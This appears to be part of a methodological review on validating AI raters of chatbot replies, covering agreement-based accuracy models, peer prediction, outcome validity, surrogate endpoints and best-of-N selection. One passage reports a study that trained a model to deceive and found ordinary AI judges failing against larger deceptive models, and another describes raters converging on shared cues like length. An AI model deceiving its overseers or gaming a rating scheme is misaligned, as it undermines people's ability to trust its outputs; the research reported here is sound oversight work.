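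Errors in human labels also make accuracy estimates less reliable when they are reused for another chatbot. In the earlier example, the measured specificity fell to 0.76 because people had labeled some harmful replies harmless. If a chatbot produced more harmful replies, people would mislabel more of them, and the measured specificity would be lower still, even if the AI rater behaved the same way.

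### Inferring accuracy from agreement

When there are no trusted labels, researchers can try to estimate the accuracy of several raters from how often they agree. The standard model, which Dawid and Skene proposed in 1979, is one of the latent-class models mentioned in Section 3. It treats the correct label of each item as unknown and gives each rater a separate error rate for each possible correct label. A computer starts with rough labels, such as the majority vote, and uses them to estimate each rater's error rates. It then recalculates the labels, giving more weight to raters that seem accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

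A simple case shows where the information comes from. Suppose three raters each do better than chance, are equally accurate on harmful and harmless replies, and make independent errors. Write *c* for twice a rater's accuracy minus 1, and *A*₁₂ for the share of replies on which raters 1 and 2 agree. Then:

2*A*₁₂ − 1 = *c*₁ × *c*₂

The three pairs of raters give three such equations for three unknowns. If the pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of replies, the only solution is that the raters are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time.

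The equations depend on conditional independence, which means that once we know the correct label, one rater's mistake tells us nothing about whether another made the same mistake. Suppose raters M and N are each right on 70 of 100 replies and share 28 of their 30 errors, because both overrate warmth. Rater V is right on 90, and its errors are unrelated to theirs. M and N agree on 96% of replies, while V agrees with each of them on 66%. The equations then give these accuracies:

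| Rater | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| M | 70% | 98% |
| N | 70% | 98% |
| V | 90% | 67% |

The model fits the high agreement between M and N by estimating that both are highly accurate, and it attributes the disagreements to errors by V. The researcher could not detect the problem from the results, because three equations with three unknowns leave no data left over to test the assumption. A few correct labels would help a great deal. V and M disagree on 34 of the 100 replies, and V is right on 27 of those, so an informed reviewer who settled 20 of these disagreements would side with V about 16 times.

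Hui and Walter showed how to estimate accuracy with only two raters, by using two groups of items. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the conditions for medical tests: the disease must be more common in one group than in the other, each test must have the same sensitivity and specificity in both groups, and the tests' errors must be independent given the true condition. With two AI raters and two chatbots, each chatbot's replies give three independent figures, such as the shares flagged by both raters, by only the first and by only the second. The resulting six figures match the six unknowns: each rater's sensitivity and specificity, and each chatbot's rate of harm. If the chatbots were equally harmful, the second chatbot's figures would add no new information.

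AI raters may not meet two of these conditions. Fiedler's biology results show that the same rater can work much better on one model's answers than on another's, and AI raters often make the same mistakes (Section 7). Hossain and colleagues point out that AI raters share training data, model families and later training, so the classical assumption of independent errors need not hold. When Kohli applied Dawid and Skene's method to nine AI raters, the combined labels were right on 70.7% of items in one collection of sentence pairs, while a simple majority vote was right on 72.0%. The method did slightly better than the vote on one of three other collections.

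When medical researchers know that two tests' errors are related, they can sometimes build that dependence into their statistical model. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis*, a study of sheep and goats, used two antibody tests that measure the same biological process, so its model allowed their errors to be related. But according to *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, the analyst has to know which tests are dependent. For AI raters, knowing which company made each one is not a reliable way to tell. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different model families. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) therefore includes the dependence between AI raters in its statistical model.

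Wrongly assuming independence may still be better than treating an imperfect reference as the truth. In simulations, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that the first approach gave biased estimates, but much better ones than the second. How well this result applies elsewhere depends on how much error the raters share. In the example above, treating M as the truth would give V an accuracy of 66%, almost the same as the model's 67%.

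Even a model that allows for dependence can't correct an error that every rater shares (Section 7).

### When rankings can be recovered

A company choosing between chatbots may not need to know how accurate its AI rater is, as long as the rater ranks them correctly. In *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) asked when this ranking can be recovered without any correct labels, even with unlimited ratings.

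If a rater giving yes-or-no ratings does better than chance and has the same sensitivity and specificity for every chatbot, the share of replies it flags rises linearly with the true share of harmful replies. The chatbot with the larger flagged share is therefore worse, though the size of the difference is unknown. Vossler and colleagues also allow for models that favour their own answers when judging. The candidates can still be ranked if there are at least four of them and at least two judges, provided each judge treats all other models alike.

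With three or more possible scores, the order can't be recovered in general. Suppose a rater gives two chatbots the following scores. The last two columns give the true averages under two assumptions about the rater.

| Chatbot | Scored 1 | Scored 2 | Scored 3 | Average if the rater is always right | Average if it gives a 2 to half the replies that deserve a 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 70% | 20% | 2.10 | 2.30 |
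| Second | 30% | 35% | 35% | 2.05 | 2.40 |

Both assumptions fit the scores perfectly, but which chatbot is better depends on the assumption. More ratings would make the percentages more precise but wouldn't show which assumption is right. Vossler and colleagues state their assumptions about the rater as probabilities and check how the ranking changes under different assumptions. This gave more accurate rankings and more realistic margins of error on several benchmarks. When two chatbots have very different scores, every plausible assumption may give the same order.

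The advice rater has eleven possible scores, so its developers face the harder case. They could instead ask it a yes-or-no question, such as whether the reply will leave the person better off. But they would still have to assume that its error rates are the same for every chatbot, and a rater that overrates warmth will make more errors on replies from a warm chatbot.

### Rewarding informative ratings

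Peer prediction scores raters without correct labels. It rewards a rating for helping to predict what another rater will say. Rewarding raters simply for agreeing would instead encourage them to give the most common answer every time.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply the idea to language models that answer questions. A third model, called the expert, first estimates the probability of one participant's answer, then sees another participant's answer and estimates it again. The second participant's score is:

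log P(first answer, given the second) − log P(first answer)

The same formula could score ratings. Suppose the expert gives a 20% chance that Ben will call a reply harmful, and raises it to 60% after seeing that Ana called it harmful. If Ben calls it harmful, Ana scores log(0.6 / 0.2), or about 1.1. If he calls it harmless, she scores log(0.4 / 0.8), or about −0.7. A rater that gives the same answer to everything never changes the expert's estimate, so it always scores 0.

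If all participants and experts start with the same beliefs about how answers are related, the method provably makes honest answering an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by departing from it alone. Under the same condition, no other equilibrium gives higher rewards on average. Qiu and colleagues regard shared beliefs as the most unrealistic condition, and prove that honesty remains approximately optimal without them if the pool of participants and experts is large and representative.

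Their experiments used questions from 85 domains. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, then retrained it on peer-prediction scores, which recovered most of the lost truthfulness even though the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. Ordinary AI judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5–20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than 100 times. This is good evidence that peer prediction works for questions with correct answers, where independent knowledge of the facts makes answers predict each other, but ratings of advice may predict each other for reasons other than accuracy.

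Suppose half of all replies are harmful, and each rater recognises harm correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. Two honest raters agree on 68% of replies, and each scores about 0.07 per reply on average. Suppose also that half of the replies are long. If the raters instead call every long reply harmful and every short one harmless, they always agree and each scores about 0.69 per reply, ten times as much, even if length is unrelated to harm.

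The guarantee doesn't rule out raters all basing their answers on a cue they can all see, such as length, because it assumes that each rater can only report or distort its own honest answer. A single rater would gain nothing by switching to length while the others stayed honest, so the raters would have to switch together. Models with similar training might do so without communicating, since they may all find the same cue easy to pick up.

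Honest raters can cause the same problem. If M and N sincerely overrate warm replies, each one's ratings will strongly predict the other's, and both will score higher than V. The developers could remove the reward for relying on length and warmth by comparing replies that are similar in both, but they would first have to know which cues the raters share.

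## Predicting later outcomes

If every rater overrates warm replies, no calculation on their ratings can reveal it, but later outcomes for the people who receive those replies might. Criterion validity is how well ratings predict an important outcome that is measured independently of them. Psychologists call it concurrent if the outcome is available at about the same time as the rating, and predictive if the outcome comes later. For example, comparing a web page's relevance score with what the searcher thought of the page tests concurrent validity, while comparing the advice rater's scores with people's wellbeing a year later tests predictive validity.

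Outcomes can reveal errors shared by human and AI raters because they are closer to what the ratings are meant to measure and don't depend on anyone's opinion of the reply. Suppose counsellors and the AI advice rater both give high scores to replies that urge an ultimatum. If people randomly assigned such replies have a worse year than people assigned other advice, the counsellors and the AI rater are both wrong, however closely they agree. This comparison requires many cases, because one person's good year may be luck and can't settle a dispute about the reply she received.

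### A rater that disagrees with people can predict better

Suppose counsellors' ratings correlate at 0.2 with wellbeing a year later, the AI advice rater's scores correlate at 0.3 with it, and the two sets of ratings correlate at 0.3 with each other. The advice rater would look poor in most of the comparisons in Section 2 because it agrees so weakly with counsellors, even though it predicts wellbeing better than they do.

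Incremental validity is how much a measure adds to the prediction that other measures already allow. To calculate it, researchers put both ratings on the same standard scale and find the weights that together best predict the outcome:

counsellors' weight = (0.2 − 0.3 × 0.3) / (1 − 0.3²) = 0.11 / 0.91 ≈ 0.12

advice rater's weight = (0.3 − 0.3 × 0.2) / (1 − 0.3²) = 0.24 / 0.91 ≈ 0.26

Each calculation starts with the rating's correlation with the outcome and subtracts the part due to its overlap with the other rating. The advice rater should get about twice the weight of the counsellors, but the counsellors' ratings still add some predictive information. The table compares the advice rater with an AI rater that imitates counsellors almost perfectly.

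| AI rater | Correlation with counsellors | Correlation with outcome | Variance explained by counsellors alone | Variance explained by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Advice rater | 0.3 | 0.3 | 4.0% | 10.3% |

An AI rater that imitates counsellors would agree closely with them and could save the cost of hiring them, but it would add almost nothing to what their ratings already predict. Weak agreement isn't a merit in itself, because a rater that gave random scores would also disagree with counsellors. Only the later outcomes can distinguish that rater from one that has noticed something counsellors missed.

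A correlation of 0.3 is modest. If scores and outcomes follow a bell curve, about 60% of the people whose replies scored in the top half would have a better-than-median year, compared with 40% of the others. By a rough calculation, developers would need to follow about 1,000 people to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a correlation of 0.3 from one of 0.2.

### Popular teachers and later results

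Human ratings can be very poor predictors of later outcomes. In *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, Carrell and West (2010) studied 10,534 students at the United States Air Force Academy, which randomly assigns students to professors in its core courses. Everyone who took introductory calculus had the same syllabus and exams, and the professors divided the marking by question, so a generous marker couldn't favour their own students. All students then had to take courses that built on calculus, including several in engineering.

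Carrell and West estimated how much each calculus professor improved students' results in calculus and in later courses. Professors' student evaluations had a rank correlation of +0.36 with their effect on calculus results and −0.31 with their effect on results in later courses. The professor who ranked last for effect on later results ranked sixth in the evaluations and seventh for effect on calculus results.

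The evidence that evaluations fail to identify teachers who help students later is stronger than the evidence that less helpful teachers get better evaluations. Scores on all six evaluation questions were negatively related to later results, but three of the relationships were not statistically significant at the 5% level. In an earlier version of the paper that covered all subjects, Carrell and West described evaluations only as "poor predictors" of later achievement. The effects were also small. A professor one standard deviation better than average at preparing students for later courses raised their results in those courses by about 5% of a standard deviation.

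Carrell and West could only speculate about the cause. The professors saw the calculus exam in advance, so the less experienced ones may have taught closely to it, while others spent time on ideas that helped students later. If an AI rater of teaching exactly reproduced the calculus students' evaluations, its developers would report perfect agreement with people, but its ratings would also have a correlation of −0.31 with later results.

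### Search results and real searchers

An early comparison in which AI raters could outperform people comes from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. In *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, presented at a 2024 conference, Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2023) had people and GPT-4 label how relevant web pages were to a search. They compared the labels with feedback from the people who had made the searches, rather than with other labellers' judgments. Their collection contained about 2.5 million pairs of results in about ten languages, and in each pair the searcher had preferred one result.

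By this standard, GPT-4's labels were 28% more accurate than those of typical crowd workers. The best crowd workers were 19% more accurate than typical ones, and Microsoft employees, mainly scientists and engineers who worked on search metrics, were 24% more accurate. Labels from third parties alone would have shown where GPT-4 and people disagreed, but not who was right. Thomas and colleagues reported that retraining parts of Bing's ranking system on the model's labels improved relevance by about as much as six months of ordinary progress.

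The test was concurrent, because searchers gave their feedback at or near the time of the search. They can usually judge a page's relevance well at that point. But Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that unreliable pages or distracting captions can sway them, so the feedback can't show whether a page that pleased someone with a health question gave correct advice.

*LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (2025) describes using AI labels to measure the effects of changes to search, but checks those labels against human labels rather than searchers' own feedback. *LLM-Driven Usefulness Judgment for Web Search Evaluation* (2025) points out that a relevant page may not be useful, for instance if the answer is hard to find in it, and compares AI usefulness ratings with those of real users. Its AI rater also receives records of what users clicked and how long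 they stayed, evidence that wouldn't exist before anyone had used the pages. A rater can match searchers well on ordinary pages and still be easy to trick, so *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025) proposes tests of "gullibility" to reveal weaknesses that the usual accuracy measures miss.

### Ratings against the results of product trials

Companies often test a change by randomly showing some users the old version and others the new one, a method called A/B testing. These tests produce many independent outcomes with a known cause, which are seldom available for validating AI raters.

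In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026), the company Squoosh reports how well AI raters predict the results of A/B tests from screenshots of two versions of a web page. The main rater, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, voted 16–20 times on each test. Fifteen practitioners with at least two years' experience of A/B testing also judged 50 tests.

| Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|
| AI rater and the recorded winner, 330 tests | 0.14 |
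| AI rater and the winner, 150 tests with statistically significant results | 0.11 |
| Practitioners and the winner, 50 tests with statistically significant results | −0.03 |
| Practitioners with one another | 0.53 |
| AI raters that differed in model or prompt, with one another | 0.74–0.88 |

The AI rater did slightly better than chance over all 330 tests, but the result for the 150 more trustworthy ones was inconclusive. The practitioners did no better than chance, and a majority vote among them got 24 of the 50 right. Their level of agreement with one another would seem acceptable in a study that used their ratings as reference labels. Their 15 opinions were equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones by the formula in Section 7.

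Dooskin suggests that people and models have learned the same folk wisdom about web design. In one case, all 36 votes from two panels favoured a sign-up page that engaged visitors gradually, but a plain page won. The AI rater also agreed better with unreliable results (0.14) than with reliable ones (0.11). Dooskin argues that this is because the agency that recorded the unreliable results had guessed at winners using the same folk wisdom, but the gap is far too small to establish that.

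The paper's title refers to a more hopeful finding. When Squoosh counted only the tests on which one version led by at least 60% of the votes, kappa on the significant results rose to 0.31 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.56). In a further check on other tests, the rater's 33 unanimous verdicts had a kappa of −0.10. They were right 76% of the time, while always choosing the new version would have been right 94% of the time. This check was too small to refute the earlier result, but it leaves little reason to rely on that result. Because Squoosh was testing its own product, its unfavourable findings are easier to believe than the favourable one.

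*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) compared AI ratings with clicks in 183 tests of headlines from the website Upworthy. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. After correction for noise in both measures, differences in the ratings explained only 2.3% of the variance in the effects on clicks. But a clear headline can satisfy readers' curiosity without a click, so the rater may still have measured clarity well. The result mainly shows that an AI rater can't predict an outcome that has little to do with the quality it rates.

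Other companies report closer relationships between ratings and outcomes. In *A/B Agent* (2026), the scores DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gave to proposed product strategies had a correlation of 0.67 with A/B test results. When one strategy helped and another did harm, the helpful one scored higher about 87% of the time. These results are much better than those of Squoosh's rater, though a written strategy contains reasons and evidence that a screenshot doesn't.

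*LLM-based User-Product Relevance Evaluation for Dynamic Product Advertising* (2026) reports that when AI ratings of an advertising system improved, clicks and purchases did too. It compared two successive versions of each of two kinds of system. Engineers had designed all these versions to be better, so ratings, clicks and purchases could easily rise together even if the ratings didn't distinguish good changes from bad ones.

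A product's success also does not necessarily validate its AI rater. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a streaming service that used an AI rater to check short explanations of its recommendations. In a five-week trial with tens of millions of members, those who saw the explanations watched 0.2% more titles that were new to them and had 0.3% more sessions in which they found something to watch than those who saw no explanations. The trial shows that the explanations helped a little, but not that explanations with higher ratings helped more.

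None of these trials measured anyone's wellbeing. Clicks, purchases and viewing are quick and easy to record, but predicting them well is weak evidence that an AI rater can predict learning, recovery in therapy or how a marriage turns out.

### How comparisons with outcomes go wrong

An outcome is a better standard than an opinion only if the comparison is fair. It often isn't, because companies see outcomes only for the replies they send. If the advice rater holds back every reply that scores below 5, nobody finds out whether some of those replies would have helped. Schultzberg points out that once a company launches changes based on AI ratings alone, it stops measuring their effects, so the ratings could stop predicting the outcome without anybody noticing.

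Selection also narrows the range of scores, which lowers correlations. The table uses the invented figures from above and assumes that scores and outcomes follow bell curves.

| Replies that people receive | Advice rater's correlation with outcome | Counsellors' correlation with outcome |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Top half by advice rater's score | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Top fifth | 0.15 | 0.14 |
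| Top tenth | 0.13 | 0.14 |

In the last row, the counsellors seem to predict slightly better than the advice rater, although they predict much worse across all replies. Selection lowers the advice rater's measured accuracy more because the company used its scores to choose the replies, so the remaining scores are nearly alike. Employers have the same problem in hiring, since they see job performance only for the candidates they hired.

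Confounding can make a useless rater look good. People with mild problems may get higher-scoring replies, perhaps because mild problems are easier to answer, and they will tend to have a better year whatever the chatbot writes. The scores would then predict wellbeing without measuring anything about the advice. Mixing different kinds of cases can create a strong relationship that is absent within each kind. Schultzberg constructs two groups of product changes. Within each group, ratings are unrelated to outcomes, but one group has higher ratings and better outcomes on average. When he combines the groups, the ratings explain 81% of the variance in outcomes.

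Developers can check for this confounding by predicting the outcome from the user's message alone. If adding the advice rater's scores doesn't improve the prediction, the scores probably reflect the user's situation. If it does, confounding is still possible because a message leaves out much about a person's life, and only randomly choosing which reply each user gets removes the problem.

Ratings can also change the outcomes used to test them. Suppose the company offers a call with a counsellor to everyone whose reply scored low, and the calls help. Those people will do better than the scores predicted, which will make the advice rater look inaccurate. The rater will look more accurate than it is if users see that a reply scored 9 and follow it with more confidence, or if the person who assesses how they are doing knows the score. Users also adapt to the chatbot itself. *When Both Sides Adapt*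 (2026) shows that people write different prompts when the model changes, so a comparison of two models on one fixed set of prompts may not predict which does better in live use.

Delay is hardest to avoid for the advice rater. *ValueBlindBench* (Chang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) addresses a similar difficulty in investment. A sound investment may lose money for two quarters and pay off over five years, while a bad one may profit by luck. The paper therefore tests whether AI ratings of investment reasoning are consistent enough to report before anyone knows the returns. Three AI raters agreed well on 1,000 decisions (average weighted kappa 0.72), but on a scale from 1 to 5, they took an average of 2.81 points off correct but very short explanations. Chang and colleagues don't treat expert judgments as the truth, because experts also have to judge before the returns are known. They can disqualify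 a rater early with their tests, but they don't claim that the ratings predict returns.

The outcome may also be a poor measure of what matters. In Section 1, new arrests were an unreliable sign of reoffending. On a wellbeing questionnaire, someone who has learned to expect less from a partner may report being content. Outcomes are also noisy. Of the 336 recorded winners in Squoosh's collection, 148 came from tests without a statistically significant result. Developers should therefore decide in advance which outcomes count and check that they are reliable, just as they would for human ratings.

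### When an early measure stands in for a later one

Medical researchers often can't wait for the outcome they care about, so they use a surrogate endpoint, an earlier measure that stands in for it. A trial might record blood pressure instead of waiting for strokes. For the advice rater, a surrogate might be how calm people feel a week after the conversation.

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict condition for a valid surrogate. Once we know a person's value on the surrogate, knowing which treatment they received must tell us nothing more about their outcome:

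P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

A correlation between the surrogate and the outcome isn't enough. In this invented trial, 100 people receive frank replies and 100 receive flattering ones.

| Replies | Calm after a week | Of those, doing well after a year | Not calm after a week | Of those, doing well after a year | Total doing well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 50 | 40 (80%) | 50 | 20 (40%) | 60 |
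| Flattering | 70 | 42 (60%) | 30 | 6 (20%) | 48 |

In both groups, people who feel calm after a week are much more likely to be doing well after a year. Flattery makes more people calm, but fewer people end up doing well. This is the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a measure that is correlated with good outcomes but makes the outcomes worse. The experiments in Section 5 suggest that flattery might do this by persuading people they have nothing to put right. The trial violates Prentice's condition because 80% of calm people do well after frank replies, but only 60% do after flattering ones.

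A company that had followed up only the people who received frank replies would expect 68 of the 100 people who received flattering replies to do well (80% of 70 plus 40% of 30). It would predict that eight more people would do well with flattering replies than with frank ones, when in fact 12 fewer did.

In 2019, the economist Susan Athey and colleagues proposed a surrogate index, which combines several early measures into one prediction of the later outcome. In the example, the index might include whether the person talked to their partner in the first week. If flattery does harm by discouraging such talks, the index would show some of that harm early. But the early measures have to capture every important way a reply affects the later outcome, and their relationship with that outcome has to be the same for the new replies as for the old ones.

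Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, apply this idea to AI raters and check whether the relationship carries over:

1. They collect both cheap ratings and expensive outcomes for one chatbot and learn to predict the outcomes from the ratings, allowing for features such as the length of the reply.
2. For each new chatbot, they collect cheap ratings for all replies and outcomes for a small sample, ideally 50–200.
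3. They calculate the average difference between the actual and predicted outcomes in the sample. If it is clearly different from zero, they learn a new relationship or decline to report a figure for that chatbot.

For the flattering replies above, the average difference would be 48% minus 68%, or −20 points, which would be easy to detect in a sample of 100 people. Landesberg and Narayan tested the method on 4,961 prompts and five versions of a chatbot. The relationship learned from one version held for three others. It failed for a version they had told to be unhelpful, whose replies were 0.31 worse than predicted on a scale from 0 to 1. With expensive ratings for only 5% of the replies, the method ranked 99% of chatbot pairs correctly.

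In this experiment, however, the "outcomes" were ratings by GPT-5, and the cheap ratings came from the smaller GPT-4.1 nano. The results show that one model's ratings can predict another's, with a useful warning when they don't, but not that either model's ratings predict what happens to people. For the advice rater, the third step would also need outcomes from people who had used the new chatbot, so the warning would arrive a year late.

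Schultzberg adds that a surrogate can work for individuals but not for decisions about products. In one trial, calm might help people because it leads them to talk things over, while in another it might hurt them because it leads them to put the conversation off. The replies could affect the outcome entirely through calm in both trials, yet a change that makes people calmer would help only in the first and do harm in the second. To know whether ratings can guide decisions, a company needs a record of how each of many past changes affected both the ratings and the outcome.

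Even when ratings have a good record of predicting outcomes, a company may still need to test most changes. In a hypothetical example, Schultzberg assumes that changes in the ratings explain 60% of the variance in the true effects on users. If the company accepts a 10% risk that a change it launches does no good, and a 10% risk that a change it rejects would have helped, it can launch 14% of changes and reject 6% without a trial, but it has to test the other 80%.

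An AI rater's error rates can differ between chatbots (Section 10), and even a small difference can reverse a comparison between them. Suppose a change to a chatbot raises its share of good replies from 63% to 65%. An AI rater approves 90% of the good replies from the old version but only 87% from the new one, perhaps because the style is unfamiliar, and wrongly approves 5% of the bad replies from each. It will approve 58.55% of the old replies and 58.30% of the new ones, so the improvement looks like a slight decline.

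### A one-year test of the advice rater

The advice rater's developers could run a randomised trial to test whether the rater predicts what it is supposed to. A single reply probably has little effect on a year of someone's life, so the trial should influence many replies to each person.

1. The developers recruit adults who ask the chatbot about a relationship and agree to take part. Anyone who reports violence goes to trained staff instead.
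2. For the next three months, the chatbot writes four replies to every message, and a safety check replaces any that could be dangerous.
3. A lottery places each person in one of three groups. The first group always receives one of the four replies at random, the second receives the reply with the highest score from the advice rater, and the third receives the reply that a model trained on thumbs-up clicks expects people to like most.
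4. Participants rate some replies on the day, report how they feel after a week, and complete a wellbeing questionnaire at the start, after three months and after a year. After a year they also say whether they are glad they received the advice.

Neither the participants nor the staff who collect the answers should know the scores or the groups. Beforehand, the developers should also fix the advice rater's model, prompt and scale, and publish their main outcome and analysis. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) similarly freezes its method for predicting user engagement before users see a change, then compares the predicted effect with the real one.

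The main comparison is between the wellbeing of the advice rater's group and that of the random group after a year. It should count everyone in the group the lottery assigned them to, whether or not they followed the advice, because those who follow it may differ from those who don't. The effect is likely to be small, since even sustained AI use brought no discernible long-term benefit in the two trials mentioned in Section 5. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, the trial would need about 1,570 people per group to finish. If wellbeing at the start correlates at 0.6 with wellbeing a year later, adjusting for it reduces the number needed to about 1,000 per group. If a quarter of the participants then drop out, the developers would need to recruit about 4,000 people across the three groups.

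The developers could also use the random group to compare the advice rater fairly with counsellors. Counsellors could rate all four replies to a sample of the group's messages without seeing the advice rater's scores. For each message, the developers would subtract the average score of the four replies from the score of the one that was sent. Because that reply was chosen at random, the difference can't reflect how serious the person's problem was. They could then use the counsellors' and the advice rater's differences together to predict wellbeing and calculate weights like those at the start of this section. The trial is large enough for the main comparison but perhaps not for this one, so the estimates might well be too imprecise to show whether the counsellors or the advice rater predict wellbeing better.

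If the advice rater's group does better, choosing replies by the rater's scores helps users of this chatbot who resemble the participants. If the thumbs-up group gives the highest ratings on the day but does no better after a year, the developers have direct evidence that approval is the wrong target. If all three groups do equally well, the trial would rule out all but small benefits from choosing between these replies, because its margin of error would be about 0.07 standard deviations. The advice rater might still be able to recognise much better or worse advice, because the four replies might have been nearly the same. Before the trial starts, the developers should have counsellors confirm that the four replies often recommend different things.

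Dropouts could still bias the result. If people whose relationships have ended stop answering, and one group has more of them, that group will look better than it is. Paying people to complete the final questionnaire would help, as would repeating the analysis assuming that the missing people did badly.

By the time the results arrive, the company will probably have replaced the chatbot and perhaps the advice rater. It can still use the stored messages, replies and outcomes from the random group to test a new version of the rater, as long as that version wasn't trained on those outcomes. To find out whether the scores still predict outcomes for new chatbots and users, the company could keep choosing randomly among safe replies for a small share of people who agree to it, and ask them a year later how they are.

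## How the intended use decides which evidence is enough

Few companies would wait a year for outcomes before using the advice rater at all, and some uses don't require it. Careful human labels are enough if a company only wants to know how often its chatbot breaks a rule against flattery, but training the chatbot on the rater's scores requires much more evidence.

### From a score to a decision

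The psychometrician Michael Kane developed the argument-based approach to validation for educational tests in the 1990s. In this approach, researchers validate a particular interpretation and use of the scores rather than the test itself. They state the claim the scores will support, list the inferences that lead from a score to a decision, and test the weakest inference, because strong evidence for the others can't make up for a weak one.

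Suppose the company wants to hold back every reply that the advice rater scores below 5. Its argument needs at least these inferences:

1. Scoring: the rater applied its rubric correctly to this reply and didn't reward length or formatting.
2. Generalisation: it would give about the same score on another run or with a reworded prompt.
3. Extrapolation: replies with higher scores leave people better off a year later.
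4. Decision: holding back replies below 5 does more good than sending them.

Agreement with counsellors mostly supports the scoring step. The extrapolation step is probably the weakest, because only later outcomes can test it directly (Section 11). Another 1,000 counsellors' ratings would therefore do little to support it. The decision can also be wrong even when every score is right. For example, withholding a reply did harm if the reply would have left the woman at 4 and a refusal leaves her at 3.

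A developer that can't test the extrapolation can make a smaller claim that reviewers can check today, for example that low-scoring replies contain factual errors or overlook signs of danger. But developers write their own validation arguments, so they can validate a smaller claim and then use the scores to support a larger one.

Borsboom and colleagues would say that using a bad pass mark misuses a rater that may still be valid (Section 6). The company has to check the pass mark whether or not this is called a validity problem.

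### Which errors each use tolerates

The table shows how four kinds of error affect four common uses.

| Error | Estimating an average | Ranking chatbots | Deciding single cases | Training a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | Cancels over many replies | Cancels over many replies | Changes decisions near the pass mark | Mostly slows learning |
| Scoring everything 1.5 points too low | Average is 1.5 points too low | No effect | Too many replies fail | Little effect if training compares replies to the same message |
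| Overrating one chatbot's style | Average is too high for that chatbot | Can reverse the ranking | Too many of that chatbot's replies pass | Teaches the style |
| Missing a rare kind of harm | Hardly any effect | Little effect unless one chatbot does it more | Lets the harm through | Can make the harm common |

A rater that is too severe by a constant amount ranks replies correctly but can hold back too many of them at a fixed pass mark. Suppose the true values of replies follow a bell curve with an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.5. A pass mark of 5 should hold back about 25% of them. A rater that scores every reply 1.5 points too low would hold back 63%. Lowering the pass mark to 3.5 would solve the problem, but developers can do that only if they know the size of the offset.

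When an AI rater's labels decide individual cases, the kind of mistake matters as well as the number. *Dear Algo* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature of Meta's social network Threads that lets users ask for changes to their feed, such as "more NBA news". An AI rater labels posts as relevant, partly relevant or irrelevant to the request, and only those labeled relevant are admitted. The researchers cared most about precision, the share of admitted posts that are relevant, because an irrelevant post that gets into a lasting feed can bring more like it, while rejecting a good post mainly leaves the user with less choice. People who judged a sample without seeing the rater's labels called 94.4% of the admitted posts relevant (uncertainty range 88.8–98.9%). A rater that screens advice for danger would instead need high recall, meaning that it catches most of the dangerous advice.

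The human labels in that audit were less reliable than a reader might assume from the 94.4%. Three people rated each of 300 pairs of request and post, and all three agreed on only 118. A fourth person's rating settled 178 of the other 182. The sample was chosen to include many borderline posts, which explains some of the disagreement.

### Choosing the best-scoring reply

Random rating errors that cancel out in an average don't cancel out when a company picks the highest-scoring reply, because an error that raises a reply's score makes it more likely to be picked.

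Suppose each score is the sum of a reply's quality and an independent error, and both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 unit. The standard deviation of the scores is then √2, or about 1.41 units. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest of 100 scores is about 2.51 × 1.41, or 3.5 units, above the average score. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread, so on average each accounts for half of that lead, and the top-scoring reply's quality is about 1.8 units above average.

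A perfect rater would have picked a reply 2.5 units better than average, so this one achieves 71% of the possible gain. In this model, that share always equals the correlation between score and quality.

The loss is greater if the error has heavier tails than a bell curve, meaning that extreme errors are more common. Suppose the rater also overrates a random 1% of replies by ten units. A set of 100 replies then has a 63% chance of including at least one of these overrated replies, and if it does, one of them will almost certainly win. The winner's average quality falls from 1.8 units above the mean to about 0.8. Choosing from only ten replies would give about 1.0, so choosing from more replies gives a worse result here. Developers could easily miss the problem, because a random validation sample of 100 replies has a 37% chance of containing none of these mistakes.

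*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured how much replies improve when an AI rater selects them. GPT-5 scored four replies to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, and its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference scores, which many teams would accept. But picking the reply it scored highest achieved only 21.0% of the improvement over a random choice that perfect selection would have achieved. It found the best reply 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

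The main reason is that 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores, and 81% in the reference scores, was between prompts. Some prompts got poor replies from every model. Both sets of scores reflected this, which raised the correlation but did not help choose between replies to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correlation was only 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so two replies to the same prompt tied in 67% of comparisons.

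Asking GPT-5 to compare replies directly worked much better, achieving 61.2% of the possible gain on 7,000 pairs, against 21.1% for separate scores. However, some of those pairs contained a deliberately bad reply, and the advantage was less consistent with four replies to choose from. Landesberg took the reference scores as given, so the study can't show whether the selected replies served anyone better. It does show that the right statistic depends on the use, since the overall correlation can still be suitable for ranking models across many prompts.

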